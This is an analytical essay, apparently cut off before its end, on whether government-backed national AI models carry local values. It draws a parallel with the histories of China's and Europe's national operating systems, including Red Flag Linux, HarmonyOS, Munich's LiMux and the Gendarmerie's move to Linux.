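# What national operating systems suggest about whose values AI models carry

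## The question and the concepts behind it

A national model, often called a sovereign model, is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that a government or company builds or funds to serve one country or region. A common reason governments give for paying for one is that it will carry the country's own values. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, made this case in February 2026 when he announced a Swedish-language model. Language models carry "history, culture, traditions, values", he told reporters, according to The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026). Sara Mazur, an executive of the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which funds Swedish AI research, said the developers would base the model on existing ones.

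That detail makes the history of national operating systems relevant. Since the late 1990s, many governments have tried to stop depending on foreign operating systems, first Microsoft's Windows and later Google's Android. They built, funded or mandated national operating systems, many of them adapted from existing software. Those campaigns are old enough to have results, while most national AI models are too new. No single study has tested the parallel. It is an inference from separate evidence about software, markets and the answers that models give, and it fails in places. For example, a language model will usually give a position on who owns Crimea if a user asks, which an operating system does not do.

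### Operating systems, kernels and distributions

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defined an operating system in its 1999 *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case against Microsoft. By its definition, an operating system is a program that controls a computer's resources, such as processor time, memory and disk space. It also supports applications, the programs people use for particular tasks, through application programming interfaces (APIs). APIs are connection points where an application can call on ready-made blocks of code in the operating system, for instance to put text on the screen.

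APIs differ between operating systems, so a program that relies on Windows APIs will generally not run on another system until somebody adapts it, which programmers call porting. Application compatibility refers to whether the programs people already use will run on the system a government wants them to use.

The court also listed what the owner of an ordinary PC would need to move to an incompatible system such as Apple's: a new computer and peripherals, time to learn the new system, new applications, and the work of replacing old files. Someone who moves to Linux can usually keep the computer but still needs the rest. A user is locked in when switching takes more money, time and work than staying, even though an alternative is as good.

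Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the core program of an operating system. A kernel loads when the computer starts, stays in memory, and manages all other programs' access to the hardware. Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991, and programmers around the world now develop it. An office worker could not use the kernel by itself. A distribution is a complete operating system built around the Linux kernel, with a desktop, a browser, fonts, an installer and its own settings. Its maintainers write few of these parts themselves. They select, adjust and package other people's work, and they often start from another distribution. Ubuntu is based on Debian, for example, and Linux Mint is based on Ubuntu.

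A government can therefore have an operating system with its own name and menus in its own language at a fairly low cost. The licences let anyone copy and change the code, so no foreign supplier can take back a copy the state already holds. But the state still needs a source of new security fixes, and it needs applications.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which together turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and keep adjusting the weights to reduce its error. The usual measure of error is

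$$L = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word, or fragment of a word, at position $t$. The error is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If seven writers in ten finish a sentence one way, the model does best by giving that ending a probability of 70%.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) infer in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that pretraining pushes a model to voice each view about as often as the people who wrote its training text did. But pretrained models are only "somewhat" aligned with the opinions in their data, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Still, this mechanism makes the Swedish plan plausible, because training a model on more Swedish text should shift its answers towards what Swedes write.

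Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what it favours. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. The raters and the people who write their instructions may live anywhere.

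Post-training can undo part of what pretraining did. Sorensen and colleagues took models from three families (Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-3) and gave versions from before and after post-training questions from international opinion surveys. They compared the answers with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they diverge. In every pairing, the post-trained version was further from the human answers. For Gemma, the distance to the Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the distance to the American ones from 0.36 to 0.52. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart. On this measure, post-training moved Gemma away from both populations by about the same amount, rather than making it more American. The models also generally concentrated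 on fewer answers after post-training. These were small models by present standards, and a multiple-choice survey is a narrow test, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's values from the nationality of its training text.

Some developers publish the weights of a finished model. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The original is called the base model, and the version with further training is a derivative model. NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips for this work, tells prospective builders of sovereign models that they can train from scratch "for full control" or fine-tune an open model, depending on the intended use and how much local data they have. Training from scratch means paying for pretraining, and computing power is concentrated in two countries. The United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing capacity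 and China 15%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The developers of Ukraine's national model chose the cheaper option and started from Gemma, as UNN reported in *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*.

A derivative of a base model is roughly like a national distribution of Linux, in that the local team changes a small part and inherits the rest. But an engineer can read Linux line by line and remove a component that the government dislikes. A model's weights are billions of numbers that can't be read this way, and the developer often withholds the texts and ratings used to produce them. If a national team finds an attitude it dislikes in a base model, it can train against it, but then has to question the model to find out whether the attitude is gone.

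### Supply, data and values

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide for itself which digital technology it uses and on what terms. People who campaign for it may want different things. One is control over supply, so that no foreign company or government can cut off a product, raise its price or change it at will. Another is control over data, so that records stay on machines under the country's own law. The Swedish prime minister described a third aim, a system whose answers reflect the values of the country that uses it.

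A country can easily get one of these without the others. A ministry that runs an unmodified American or Chinese open-weight model on its own servers has secured its data and much of its supply, but has not changed the model's values. A foreign company could carefully tune a model to Swedish opinion and serve it from a data centre in Virginia, but Sweden would then have secured neither its data nor its supply.

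Official statements tend to combine several aims. In *Sweden's AI strategy*, the Government of Sweden argues in a single paragraph that adapting models with Swedish material will give values in Sweden "greater influence" on their output, reduce disinformation and make it easier to comply with regulations. The same paragraph says that local control of data can strengthen digital sovereignty. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, lists the benefits separately in his article *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?* The first is that services need not store data abroad, and the second is the analysis of battlefield data. He mentions Ukrainian history and library collections as training material. A colleague of his at the ministry gave values more prominence, telling the reporters of RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA* that models must answer political and historical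 questions without bias against Ukraine, and that there should be no doubt about Crimea.

Sellers have encouraged the idea too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in 2024 that a national AI "codifies your culture".

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, sort the motives into national security, economic competitiveness, culture and values, and influence over international rules. The cultural motive includes a fear of an "AI monoculture", in which systems trained mostly on Western and English-language sources don't reflect local languages, customs and law. Singapore's developers wanted to avoid a West Coast American bias, and Taiwan's wanted a counterweight to Chinese models. The report's central finding is that almost no country can control the whole supply chain, from minerals and chips to applications.

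The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports work on the Linux kernel, has published the best available figures on how much values matter compared with other reasons for interest in sovereign AI. For *The State of Sovereign AI*, Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues (2025) asked people what was driving this interest and let them choose as many reasons as they liked.

| Reason for interest in sovereign AI | Share choosing it |
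| --- | --- |
| Data sovereignty and control | 72% |
| National security | 69% |
| Economic competitiveness | 48% |
| Regulatory compliance | 44% |
| Cultural alignment and values | 31% |

The 233 respondents answered online in May and June 2025. The foundation recruited them through its subscribers, members, partner communities and social media, and hired a panel provider to widen the sample. Of these, 34% lived in the United States, 31% in Europe and 27% in the Asia-Pacific region. The largest groups by job were managers, executives and software developers. The respondents were people in and around the technology business, giving their opinion about why others are interested. They do not represent governments, let alone the public, and people who follow the Linux Foundation probably care more than most about control over software. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but values came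 last by a clear margin, and Fedorov's list has much the same order.

Of the same respondents, 84% called access to a model's weights and architecture very important for sovereign AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports in *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI* that 69% said the same of freedom from vendor lock-in. Open weights help most with data and supply, which may be why they appeal so much to people with these priorities.

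### What it means for a model to serve differing values

A model's expressed values are the preferences, moral judgements and political positions that show in its answers, whatever their cause. Pluralism is the aim of making AI systems serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues showed that this aim can mean at least three things and defined each precisely enough to test. The question "Should grown children take their ageing parents into their own home?" can illustrate these three meanings.

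An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. On the question about parents, the model would explain that many people see this as a duty, others think professional care is better for everyone, and others would leave the decision to the parents. Somebody has to decide which answers fall inside the window, and a badly drawn window presents weak positions as equal to strong ones.

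A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective a user or developer specifies. It would say yes if asked to reply from a Confucian view of family duty, giving reasons that a Confucian would recognise, and no if asked to reply as someone who believes that care of the old is the state's job. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the answer is not enough to show this kind of pluralism, because the new answer may be a caricature of the group it is meant to represent.

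A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{population}}(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer. Suppose that 60% of a country's people say yes to taking parents in, 30% say no and 10% are unsure. Put the question to the model a hundred times, asking for a one-word reply, and it should say yes about sixty times. This is useful for simulating a survey and odd in an adviser. It also reproduces ugly opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it requires somebody to choose the population.

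Promises about national values rarely specify any of this. A model "with Swedish values" might match the spread of opinion among Swedes, or it might always give the majority's answer, which would leave out many Swedes. The Ukrainian demand about Crimea is for one firm answer, which none of the three definitions describes. Fifty national models that each gave firm answers would carry many values between them, but each user might meet only one set.

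### Two expectations

The hope behind national models is that they will diversify the values AI models carry. If they do, models from different countries should answer contested questions differently, in ways that resemble the differences between their populations, and local training should produce these differences. Differences that come only from the language of the question or the choice of an American or Chinese base model would not count.

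National operating systems suggest a less hopeful outcome, in which national AI models look local but still depend on foreign developers. If so, we would expect most national models to be derived from a few foreign base models, and their makers to need those foreign developers again for each new generation. We would also expect the base model's values to appear in the national model wherever the local team did not train against them.

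Both can be true of the same model. A Ukrainian derivative of Gemma might never change its position on Crimea and still answer the question about ageing parents just as Google's model does.

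## Case history of China's attempts to replace Windows and Android

China has been trying to replace foreign operating systems since 1999, with widely varying results. Red Flag Linux, the best-known early attempt, closed in 2014. Some government offices are now moving from Windows to Chinese systems because the state tells them to. Huawei's HarmonyOS ran on 22% of smartphones sold in mainland China in the third quarter of 2026. All three had official support, so comparing them helps show what else such a project needs.

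### Red Flag Linux

The Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, launched Red Flag Linux on 10 August 1999 with Founder, a company belonging to Peking University, and the American computer maker Compaq. *RedFlag Linux OS with Chinese platform* (Wang, 1999) describes a launch focused mostly on Chinese-language support. The developers promised a complete Chinese environment, with fonts from Founder, on the same Linux kernel that other distributions used.

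Searls traces Red Flag's funding to the state in *Raising the Red Flag*. The government-owned Shanghai NewMargin Venture Capital provided finance, and by March 2001 an investment arm of the Ministry of Information Industry was the second-largest shareholder. Officials wanted to weaken Microsoft's hold on the PC market and disliked running code that Microsoft would not let them inspect. In December 2001 the city of Beijing gave contracts to six local suppliers, including Red Flag, and rejected Microsoft.

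In January 2000, a Chinese newspaper reported that the government had banned Windows 2000 from its offices. Officials denied it within days, as Penni noted in *Raise the Red Flag Linux*, but some accounts still repeat the story. Tozzi (2014), in *Chinese Red Flag Linux Open Source OS Goes Under*, writes that the government ordered ministries to switch to Red Flag. The evidence of pressure is firmer for 2003. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Microsoft Suffers Chinese Triple Whammy*, Chinese newspapers reported that August that ministries would have to buy domestic Linux-based software at their next upgrade. A couple of weeks later, Microsoft demanded full licence fees for software in Shanghai's schools, and the authorities responded by replacing its programs on the students' computers with domestic ones.

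It is hard to establish how many people used Linux as a result. Zhongyuan Zheng, a vice-president of Red Flag, said in an eWeek interview, *China's Red Flag Sees Desktop as Linux Battlefield* (2005), that about 30% of desktops in China ran Linux and about 60% ran Microsoft's systems. Two years later, Fortune reported that Windows ran on as many as 90% of the country's 120 million PCs, a figure that Vaughan-Nichols (2007) cites in *How Microsoft Bought China*. Zheng was selling Linux, and he may have been counting computers sold with Linux installed, many of which did not keep it for long.

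Alibaba Cloud's *Red Flag dissolved domestic operating system dream broken*, a rough machine translation of a Chinese newspaper report, explains why. To fight piracy, regulators banned the sale of PCs without an operating system. Lenovo, Dell and others installed Red Flag to keep their costs down, and customers then replaced it with pirated Windows.

Piracy took away the main attraction of a free system, because people who could copy Windows for nothing saved no money by switching to a system with fewer programs. Microsoft's Bill Gates said that if people were going to steal software, he wanted them to steal Microsoft's, because they would get "sort of addicted" and the company could work out how to collect later. Techdirt's *Microsoft Cracks Down On Windows Piracy In China* (2009) recalls the remark and reports that when Microsoft did try to collect, a group that had been distributing pirated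 Windows started offering a copy of Ubuntu Linux made to look like Windows XP.

Microsoft also cut its prices. By 2007 a Chinese student could buy Windows and Office together for $3. *Microsoft's Big Win in China*, on OSNews, quotes a commentator who concluded that Red Flag had been little more than a "bargaining chip" that helped the Chinese government win lower prices and concessions on access to Microsoft's source code. On that view, the government benefited from funding Red Flag even though few people used it. But piracy also gave Microsoft a reason to cut prices, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

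The other obstacle was missing software. In 2014 the South China Morning Post reported that few developers wrote applications or drivers for Chinese operating systems, and users could not count on a printer or camera working. NeoKylin, the domestic system with the most users, could not run QQ, an instant messenger with more than 200 million users. QQ was made by Tencent, a Chinese company, so the lack of support did not come only from foreign companies. A government engineer who had used Red Flag for a time said it was like cycling on a ring road, lonely and "politically correct, even cool sometimes, but quite exhausting".

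Having few users also made the systems less secure, even though security was one of the reasons for building them. Security companies around the world looked for flaws in Windows, and Microsoft kept fixing them, but flaws in a system with few users could remain for years. Liu Qing, an information security expert in Shanghai, told the newspaper that he understood the fear of foreign back doors but thought domestic systems might be easier to break into.

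Red Flag's finances were poor, though the extent is disputed. The South China Morning Post reported that the company's annual revenue never passed 10 million yuan, about $1.6 million at the time. Its largest shareholder, a software business of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, seems to have made the same claim, but a Red Flag executive called it impossible, according to Alibaba Cloud's text. Either way, the company needed state support. A single government project for desktop operating systems was worth 70 million yuan, at least seven years' revenue if the shareholder was right.

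The company also had eight shareholders who often disagreed, and any partner could veto a major decision. According to the executive, this left the company unable to carry out any strategy. In 2013 the money from the state projects stopped arriving. Employees accused the largest shareholder of withholding it. The shareholder replied that Red Flag had lost many of its technical staff and that the business itself was the problem.

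Red Flag closed in stages, so reports give different months for its end. The board voted to dissolve the company on 13 December 2013. On 10 February 2014, a notice went up on its locked doors in Beijing, and Red Flag ended all its employment contracts. It declared bankruptcy on 27 June. Wan reports in *Chinese software pioneer Red Flag bites the dust* that about 150 employees, unpaid since the previous April, were claiming some 15 million yuan from the largest shareholder.

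Wan also quotes an analyst at the market researcher IDC, who blamed weak brand awareness, a lack of sustained investment and competition from Red Hat and SUSE. Linux itself was not the whole problem, because Red Flag, once the world's second-largest Linux distributor, lost business to foreign firms selling distributions built from the same free code.

### The government desktop

In spring 2014, Microsoft stopped issuing regular security updates for Windows XP. More than half of Chinese desktops still ran it, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Linux Distributor Red Flag Software Disappears Overnight*. Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called the end of support a major security incident. In an interview that Ubuntu Kylin republished as *XP stop update service, domestic alternative is a two-step process* (2014), he urged users to move to a domestic system rather than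 Windows 8.

That year the government forbade public agencies and state-owned companies to install Windows 8, without giving a reason, and offered them several domestic systems through its procurement service. But it could not make everyone leave Windows. The South China Morning Post reported that the command room of the Beijing Aerospace Flight Control Centre still ran Windows XP because space scientists needed reliable software.

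Kylin, another of the domestic systems, has a history as long as Red Flag's. According to *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* (Thévenet, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2023), the project dates to 2001 and was meant to handle the Chinese language and work with software commonly used in China. It was also meant to reduce dependence on American software and let Chinese engineers audit the code. The developers started from FreeBSD, a free operating system from the United States, and switched to Linux in 2010. From 2013 they worked with Canonical, the British company behind Ubuntu, on a version called Ubuntu Kylin. A newer version, openKylin, is separate from Ubuntu Kylin but shares many of its packages. The other main candidate to replace Windows is UOS, a Linux distribution from the Chinese company Tongxin.

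The wider procurement programme is called Xinchuang, short for a Chinese phrase meaning "innovation in information technology applications". Under it, government bodies and state-owned companies replace foreign chips, operating systems, databases and office software with Chinese ones. Preferring domestic products does not imply preferring open source, and Thévenet and colleagues found no formal policy on buying open-source software for Chinese public administration. They suggest that China had instead dealt with many of its security worries by using the size of its market to make American companies adapt their products.

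Microsoft's government edition of Windows 10 came out of that bargaining. In 2016 Microsoft and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group formed a joint venture, C&M Information Technologies, to make Windows 10 meet Beijing's security requirements. Its engineers added Chinese-developed security features and disabled some of Microsoft's functions. Antipov (2026), in *Без Edge, без Cortana, без доверия властей* ("Without Edge, without Cortana, without the authorities' trust"), lists Microsoft's browser and voice assistant among the missing parts. China Electronics Technology Group had also helped found the company behind NeoKylin, so it had an interest both in Windows and in a system meant to replace it.

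Of China's attempts, this edition most resembles a derivative AI model, because the joint venture changed the parts the state objected to and relied on Microsoft for the rest. The changes satisfied Beijing for several years, but in August 2026 the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall the edition, as Bloomberg reported in *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026). The order surprised some agency employees, although it brought the removal forward by only several months, since the joint venture had already planned to retire the product in February 2027.

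Bloomberg's unnamed sources attributed the order to data security concerns but did not say what the weakness was. Microsoft said it knew of no security incident affecting the product, which was still receiving regular updates. Stan (2026) notes in *China is ripping Windows 10 out of its state agencies* that Microsoft had by then ended support for standard Windows 10. Nobody has said how many bodies received the order or how many computers it covers. The order shows how a mandate can work where persuasion failed, because agencies must remove Windows whether or not their staff like the replacement.

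Ordinary users are under no such order, and most evidence suggests they stayed with Windows. The Institute of Software, which had created Red Flag, put the market share of all domestic systems at less than 1% in 2014. Thévenet and colleagues concluded in 2023 that China still relied mainly on international products despite many attempts to promote an alternative. Neither source covers home computers in 2026, when Huawei also sells PCs with HarmonyOS, so the current gap between offices and homes is uncertain.

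Removing Windows does not end the Chinese state's or Chinese companies' dependence on other Microsoft products. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services.

### HarmonyOS

Chinese phone operating systems had a record of failure before Huawei's. In 2011 the state-owned operator China Unicom launched Wo Phone, with support from the national programme for chips and basic software that also funded some of Red Flag's work. Wo Phone could not run Android apps and came only on cheap phones, costing 1,000 to 2,000 yuan. Manufacturers had to pay 30 yuan per handset, while Android was free and already had more than half of the market. In 2014 another company bought the firm that had developed Wo Phone for about 30 million yuan. Huawei was using Android at the time, to save money and keep its phones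 compatible with existing software and hardware.

In 2019, the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which stopped it from buying American technology without Washington's approval. Huawei launched HarmonyOS a few months later, in August, according to The Star's *Huawei’s HarmonyOS on more than 55m phones*. The restrictions deprived Huawei's new phones of Google's apps and services, but the company could still use Android's open-source code. Early HarmonyOS phones used that code, so people could keep running their Android apps.

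Huawei took five years to end that arrangement. HarmonyOS 5, introduced in October 2024, no longer runs Android apps, as TechNode notes in *Huawei's native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026). Developers therefore had to make new versions of their apps. In June 2026 Huawei said that its store offered more than 400,000 apps and services, and that more than 23,000 of them had completed "native HarmonyOS adaptation", according to China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026). The second number is the better guide to how many developers have made new versions. A few thousand good apps can cover most of what people do on a phone if they are the right ones, but neither total shows whether HarmonyOS has those apps.

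Several impressive figures for HarmonyOS are in circulation, and they count different things:

- A vice-minister of industry, Ke Jixin, counted more than 55 million smartphones running HarmonyOS at the end of March 2026. That is roughly one for every 25 people in China.
- Huawei counted more than 90 million devices running HarmonyOS 6 or 7 in late September, including tablets and PCs.
- Qimiao Toolbox, an independent tracker that uses data from Huawei's app store, estimated in November that HarmonyOS 5 and later versions had passed 100 million installations.
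- The industry ministry put the OpenHarmony ecosystem at more than 1.35 billion devices, according to TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world’s third-largest mobile operating system, China’s MIIT says* (2026). OpenHarmony is the open-source project on which Huawei builds HarmonyOS, and companies also use it in cars, household appliances and factories.

The most useful series comes from the market researcher Counterpoint, which estimates each system's share of quarterly smartphone sales. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts HarmonyOS at 22% of sales in mainland China, behind Android at 60% and ahead of Apple's iOS at 18%. HarmonyOS has 5% of sales worldwide, which makes it the third-largest mobile system, as the ministry says, out of the three that Counterpoint lists.

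Counterpoint Research also publishes figures for phone brands, which track the operating system's share closely.

| Quarter | Huawei's share of phone shipments in China | HarmonyOS's share of phone sales in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 18% | 17% |
| Q3 2025 | 16% | 17% |
| Q4 2025 | 14% | 16% |
| Q1 2026 | 20% | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | 23% | 24% |

The small differences are unsurprising, since phones shipped to shops in one quarter may sell in the next. HarmonyOS grows when more people buy Huawei phones, whether or not they buy them for the operating system. Counterpoint attributes the growth in the second quarter of 2026 partly to Huawei's use of Chinese component suppliers, which protected it from a steep rise in memory prices, and partly to one popular model, the Enjoy 90 Pro Max. IDC's *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China’s Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026) similarly reports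 that costs pushed most Android makers to raise their prices, while Huawei's shipments grew by 19.4% in a market that shrank by 4.3%. In the third quarter, Counterpoint warned that Huawei's own price increases might slow its growth.

In the same Counterpoint series, HarmonyOS had 17% of sales in China in the third quarter of 2024, just before Huawei introduced the version that can't run Android apps, and 17% a year later. This suggests that giving up Android apps did not drive many customers away, but the evidence is rough. Counterpoint does not separate the versions, and older Huawei models kept selling, so some of the later buyers may have had a phone that still ran Android apps.

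### Mandate, sanctions, hardware and quality

Official support alone did little for Red Flag. The state financed it and bought it, and PC makers installed it to satisfy a regulation, but nobody could make people keep it on their home computers. Wo Phone also had state money. Mandates have more effect inside government, where Beijing can order agencies to remove Windows, and such orders created much of the current opportunity for Kylin and UOS. HarmonyOS has had official help too. Thévenet and colleagues describe a Shenzhen city plan for 2023 to 2025 that called on local government and state-owned companies to use it in public projects, from schools to water supply. Such support may help explain the use of OpenHarmony in industry, but it poorly explains why millions of people buy Huawei phones.

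Sanctions probably explain why Huawei replaced Android. Before 2019 it had good commercial reasons to keep using Android, and Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, which did not face the same restrictions, still use it. These companies sell to the same Chinese public under the same government, so they are the closest thing to a control group. The comparison suggests that neither patriotism nor industrial policy was enough to make a successful phone maker give up Android. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei also had unusually large engineering resources. A weaker company under the same restrictions might have stopped making phones.

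HarmonyOS reached users largely because Huawei controlled the hardware. Red Flag came on other companies' computers, and a buyer could replace it with a pirated copy of Windows in an evening. Huawei decides what its phones run, and few people try to change a phone's operating system. Huawei could also move its customers in steps, first to a system that still ran Android apps and later to one that did not. By then developers had a large group of Huawei owners to write for, whereas Wo Phone had started with almost no users.

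The evidence about quality is weaker. Users found the early desktop systems poor. Ke says that domestic software has become smoother and easier to use, but he is an official responsible for promoting it. Huawei's phone sales show that many buyers find HarmonyOS good enough, but not that they prefer it to Android. Quality also depends partly on the other causes. Developers write apps and fix bugs for systems that people use, so a mandate or a popular phone can improve an operating system over a few years.

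China's history alone can't show how much each cause mattered, because the causes changed together. When Huawei needed its own system, it faced American sanctions and had a strong phone business, a supportive government and a domestic market full of Chinese apps. Red Flag had only the supportive government, and it competed with free copies of Windows. The attempts were also not independent of each other. Two decades of public spending on Linux may have trained engineers who later worked on better systems, so Red Flag may have helped its successors even though it failed. China is also far larger than most countries that want digital sovereignty. A Chinese company that loses access to foreign technology can still sell to 1.4 billion people, and Microsoft had a reason to make a special edition of Windows for the Chinese government that it would not have for most others.

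## Case histories from Europe, Russia and other states

European public bodies began leaving Microsoft's products a few years after China did, mostly on a smaller scale. In *Searching for European Alternatives*, Sarkar (2026) compared the stated reasons and planned replacements in 22 of their decisions from 2005 to 2025. Before about 2020, public bodies usually said the dominant software cost too much or that they wanted to avoid lock-in. Since then they have mostly cited digital sovereignty.

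Cost was a stated reason for ten of the 15 decisions before 2020, and sovereignty for only one, Barcelona's digital plan of 2016. Sovereignty was a stated reason for six of the seven later decisions, and cost for three. Nearly all the early switchers chose open-source programs such as LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. In 2025 the Dutch parliament called instead for investment in private companies and home-grown state alternatives, and Copenhagen and Aarhus looked for European suppliers. Sarkar links the change to the European Commission, which put technological sovereignty into its digital strategy in February 2020.

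Sarkar searched the open web from June to December 2025, along with sites that follow such decisions, including The Register and the Free Software Foundation Europe, and followed links from one case to the next. Most of the evidence comes from press releases, government pages and news reports rather than academic studies. Because there is no complete list of European software decisions to sample from, Sarkar chose prominent and varied cases, so the totals can't show how common each motive is across Europe. Three bodies appear twice, and the search probably missed cases that nobody had described in English. Most of the decisions concern office programs, which are easier to replace than an operating system.

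Public statements are a weak guide to motives. Sarkar accepts that governments may have relabelled old worries about cost and lock-in as sovereignty once that became the official word. Munich's history supports that suspicion. The city chose Linux in the early 2000s mainly to become independent of its suppliers, even though its consultants expected Microsoft to be slightly cheaper. This counted as avoiding lock-in then, but a city making the same choice in 2025 would probably have called it sovereignty. Munich is not among the 22 decisions, and Sarkar mentions it only as a place that reversed its decision, along with Vienna and the police and tax administration of Lower Saxony, leaving the reasons to other researchers.

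### Munich's LiMux

In the early 2000s all of Munich's office PCs ran Windows NT 4.0, and the city was fairly satisfied with it until Microsoft announced it would end support. Christian Ude, the mayor, later complained that the company had told a customer with tens of thousands of machines to take it or leave it, according to the German computer magazine c't (2020).

The European Commission's *Declaration of Independence* (2011) gives consultants' five-year cost estimates, including staff and training, as €35 million for Microsoft's products and €37 million for Linux. The Microsoft option would also have required Active Directory, the company's system for managing users and computers, which would have made it harder to leave Microsoft later. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, interrupted a skiing holiday to offer the mayor extra discounts in person. The council still chose Linux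 in 2003 and, according to the Commission, decided on 16 June 2004 to go ahead and invite bids.

The project paused that summer while lawyers examined the risk from software patents. The migration began in 2005, and the first PCs with LiMux, the city's own distribution, followed in autumn 2006. Most departments first installed the Firefox browser, the Thunderbird mail program and OpenOffice, the forerunner of LibreOffice, on their Windows machines, and replaced Windows later. By August 2008, 8,500 of 14,000 workplaces used OpenOffice but only 1,200 used LiMux.

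Munich had aimed to move 80% of its workplaces to LiMux and reached that goal in 2012, when about 15,000 workplaces were in scope. Silicon UK says the rollout ended in 2013 and counts about 14,800 LiMux users. *Open Source Software Adoption* (Silic and Back, 2017) reports that the whole effort took ten years and covered 15,000 PCs.

Munich's migration to LiMux looked less complete when measured against the whole administration, which had grown to about 29,000 computer users by 2017. About 40% of users then had Windows machines, according to The Register's *Munich council* (2017). Thomas Bönig, who took over the city's IT in 2018, told c't that LiMux had run on 65 to 75% of machines. The figures differ in date and counting method, but they all indicate that Munich was maintaining two operating systems at once.

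Ude's successor, Dieter Reiter, distanced himself from LiMux when he took office in 2014. The council voted to return to Microsoft in February 2017 and approved the move to Windows 10 that November. Reiter's Social Democrats and the conservative CSU voted for it, while the Greens and two smaller parties voted against. Silicon UK put the cost of 29,000 Windows desktops at €49.3 million, part of a wider €89 million IT overhaul.

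People who took part still disagree about why this happened. City officials mostly blame specialist applications, the programs a department needs for its particular duties. In 2008 the project team counted 300 of them and planned to turn them into web applications that any browser could run. If that failed, the team would run the Windows program on a Linux PC through an emulator or a virtual machine, or on a central server, and would keep a Windows PC only as a last resort. Nine years later Anne Hübner, a Social Democrat on the council, told The Register that about half of the 800 or so programs the city needed did not run on Linux and many others needed workarounds. Bönig said that more and more suppliers had withdrawn their Linux versions.

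Critics of the reversal point to how Munich organised its IT. Each department had run its own computers, and in 2006 they had 13,700 document templates between them, almost one per employee. The city centralised IT while introducing Linux. Judith Greif, a Green politician, told c't that some departments resented the loss of control, disparaged the new software and blocked it, which raised the cost. She also blamed old hardware and too few support staff. Accenture, which the city hired to review its IT, found that the most important problems were organisational. Accenture was a Microsoft partner, so this finding is more persuasive than a verdict against Linux would have been.

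Jaehne's (2024) slides on the lessons of LiMux show how the two explanations overlap. Office workers had built their own procedures from copied templates, very complicated spreadsheets and data they moved by hand between programs. Some also relied on applications written for old versions of Windows. An IT department can list the applications it has bought but may not know about these procedures until they stop working.

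The consultancy PwC also criticised the software itself in 2019. It said Munich had customised Ubuntu so heavily that the city gained little from other people's work on the system, and that it needed more than ten developers of its own. Bönig similarly said that the city had become less dependent on Microsoft in some areas but then depended on its in-house developers, and that its partners in other administrations dropped out over time.

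Accounts differ on whether the decision was political. Munich's IT chief at the time said in March 2017 that it was, and that Linux was working (Softpedia, 2017). Bönig called the decision purely practical, but he arrived the year after the vote. He also cited surveys in which staff criticised the city's IT. Matthias Kirschner of the Free Software Foundation Europe replied to such complaints in 2017 that nobody had studied whether LiMux, the migration or poor support had made people unhappy.

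These explanations are compatible. The specialist applications forced the city to pay for two systems, which gave opponents a good argument, and the change of mayor gave them a chance to use it. A council more committed to LiMux might have kept paying. The available evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### The French Gendarmerie

The Gendarmerie, a French police force with military status, also replaced its office software before its operating system. It completed a move to OpenOffice in 2005 and started work on GendBuntu, its version of Ubuntu, in 2008. Microsoft was replacing Windows XP with Vista at the time, so staying with Windows would also have meant retraining staff. Fermigier (2026), relying on France's Court of Auditors, writes in *Logiciel libre* that the Gendarmerie finished the switch in 2014.

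General Marc Boget, who runs the agency that provides IT to both the police and the Gendarmerie, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that only 1,054 of 80,000 workstations still used Windows (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2026). *Ils vivent sans Microsoft depuis 20 ans, eux* (Boero, 2026) gives 72,000 computers on Linux, while *France orders all government ministries to ditch Windows for Linux* (The Next Web, 2026) gives 103,164 in June 2024, or 97% of the total. The counts may differ because they include different kinds of machine. Windows has at most about 3% of machines by either Boget's figures or The Next Web's.

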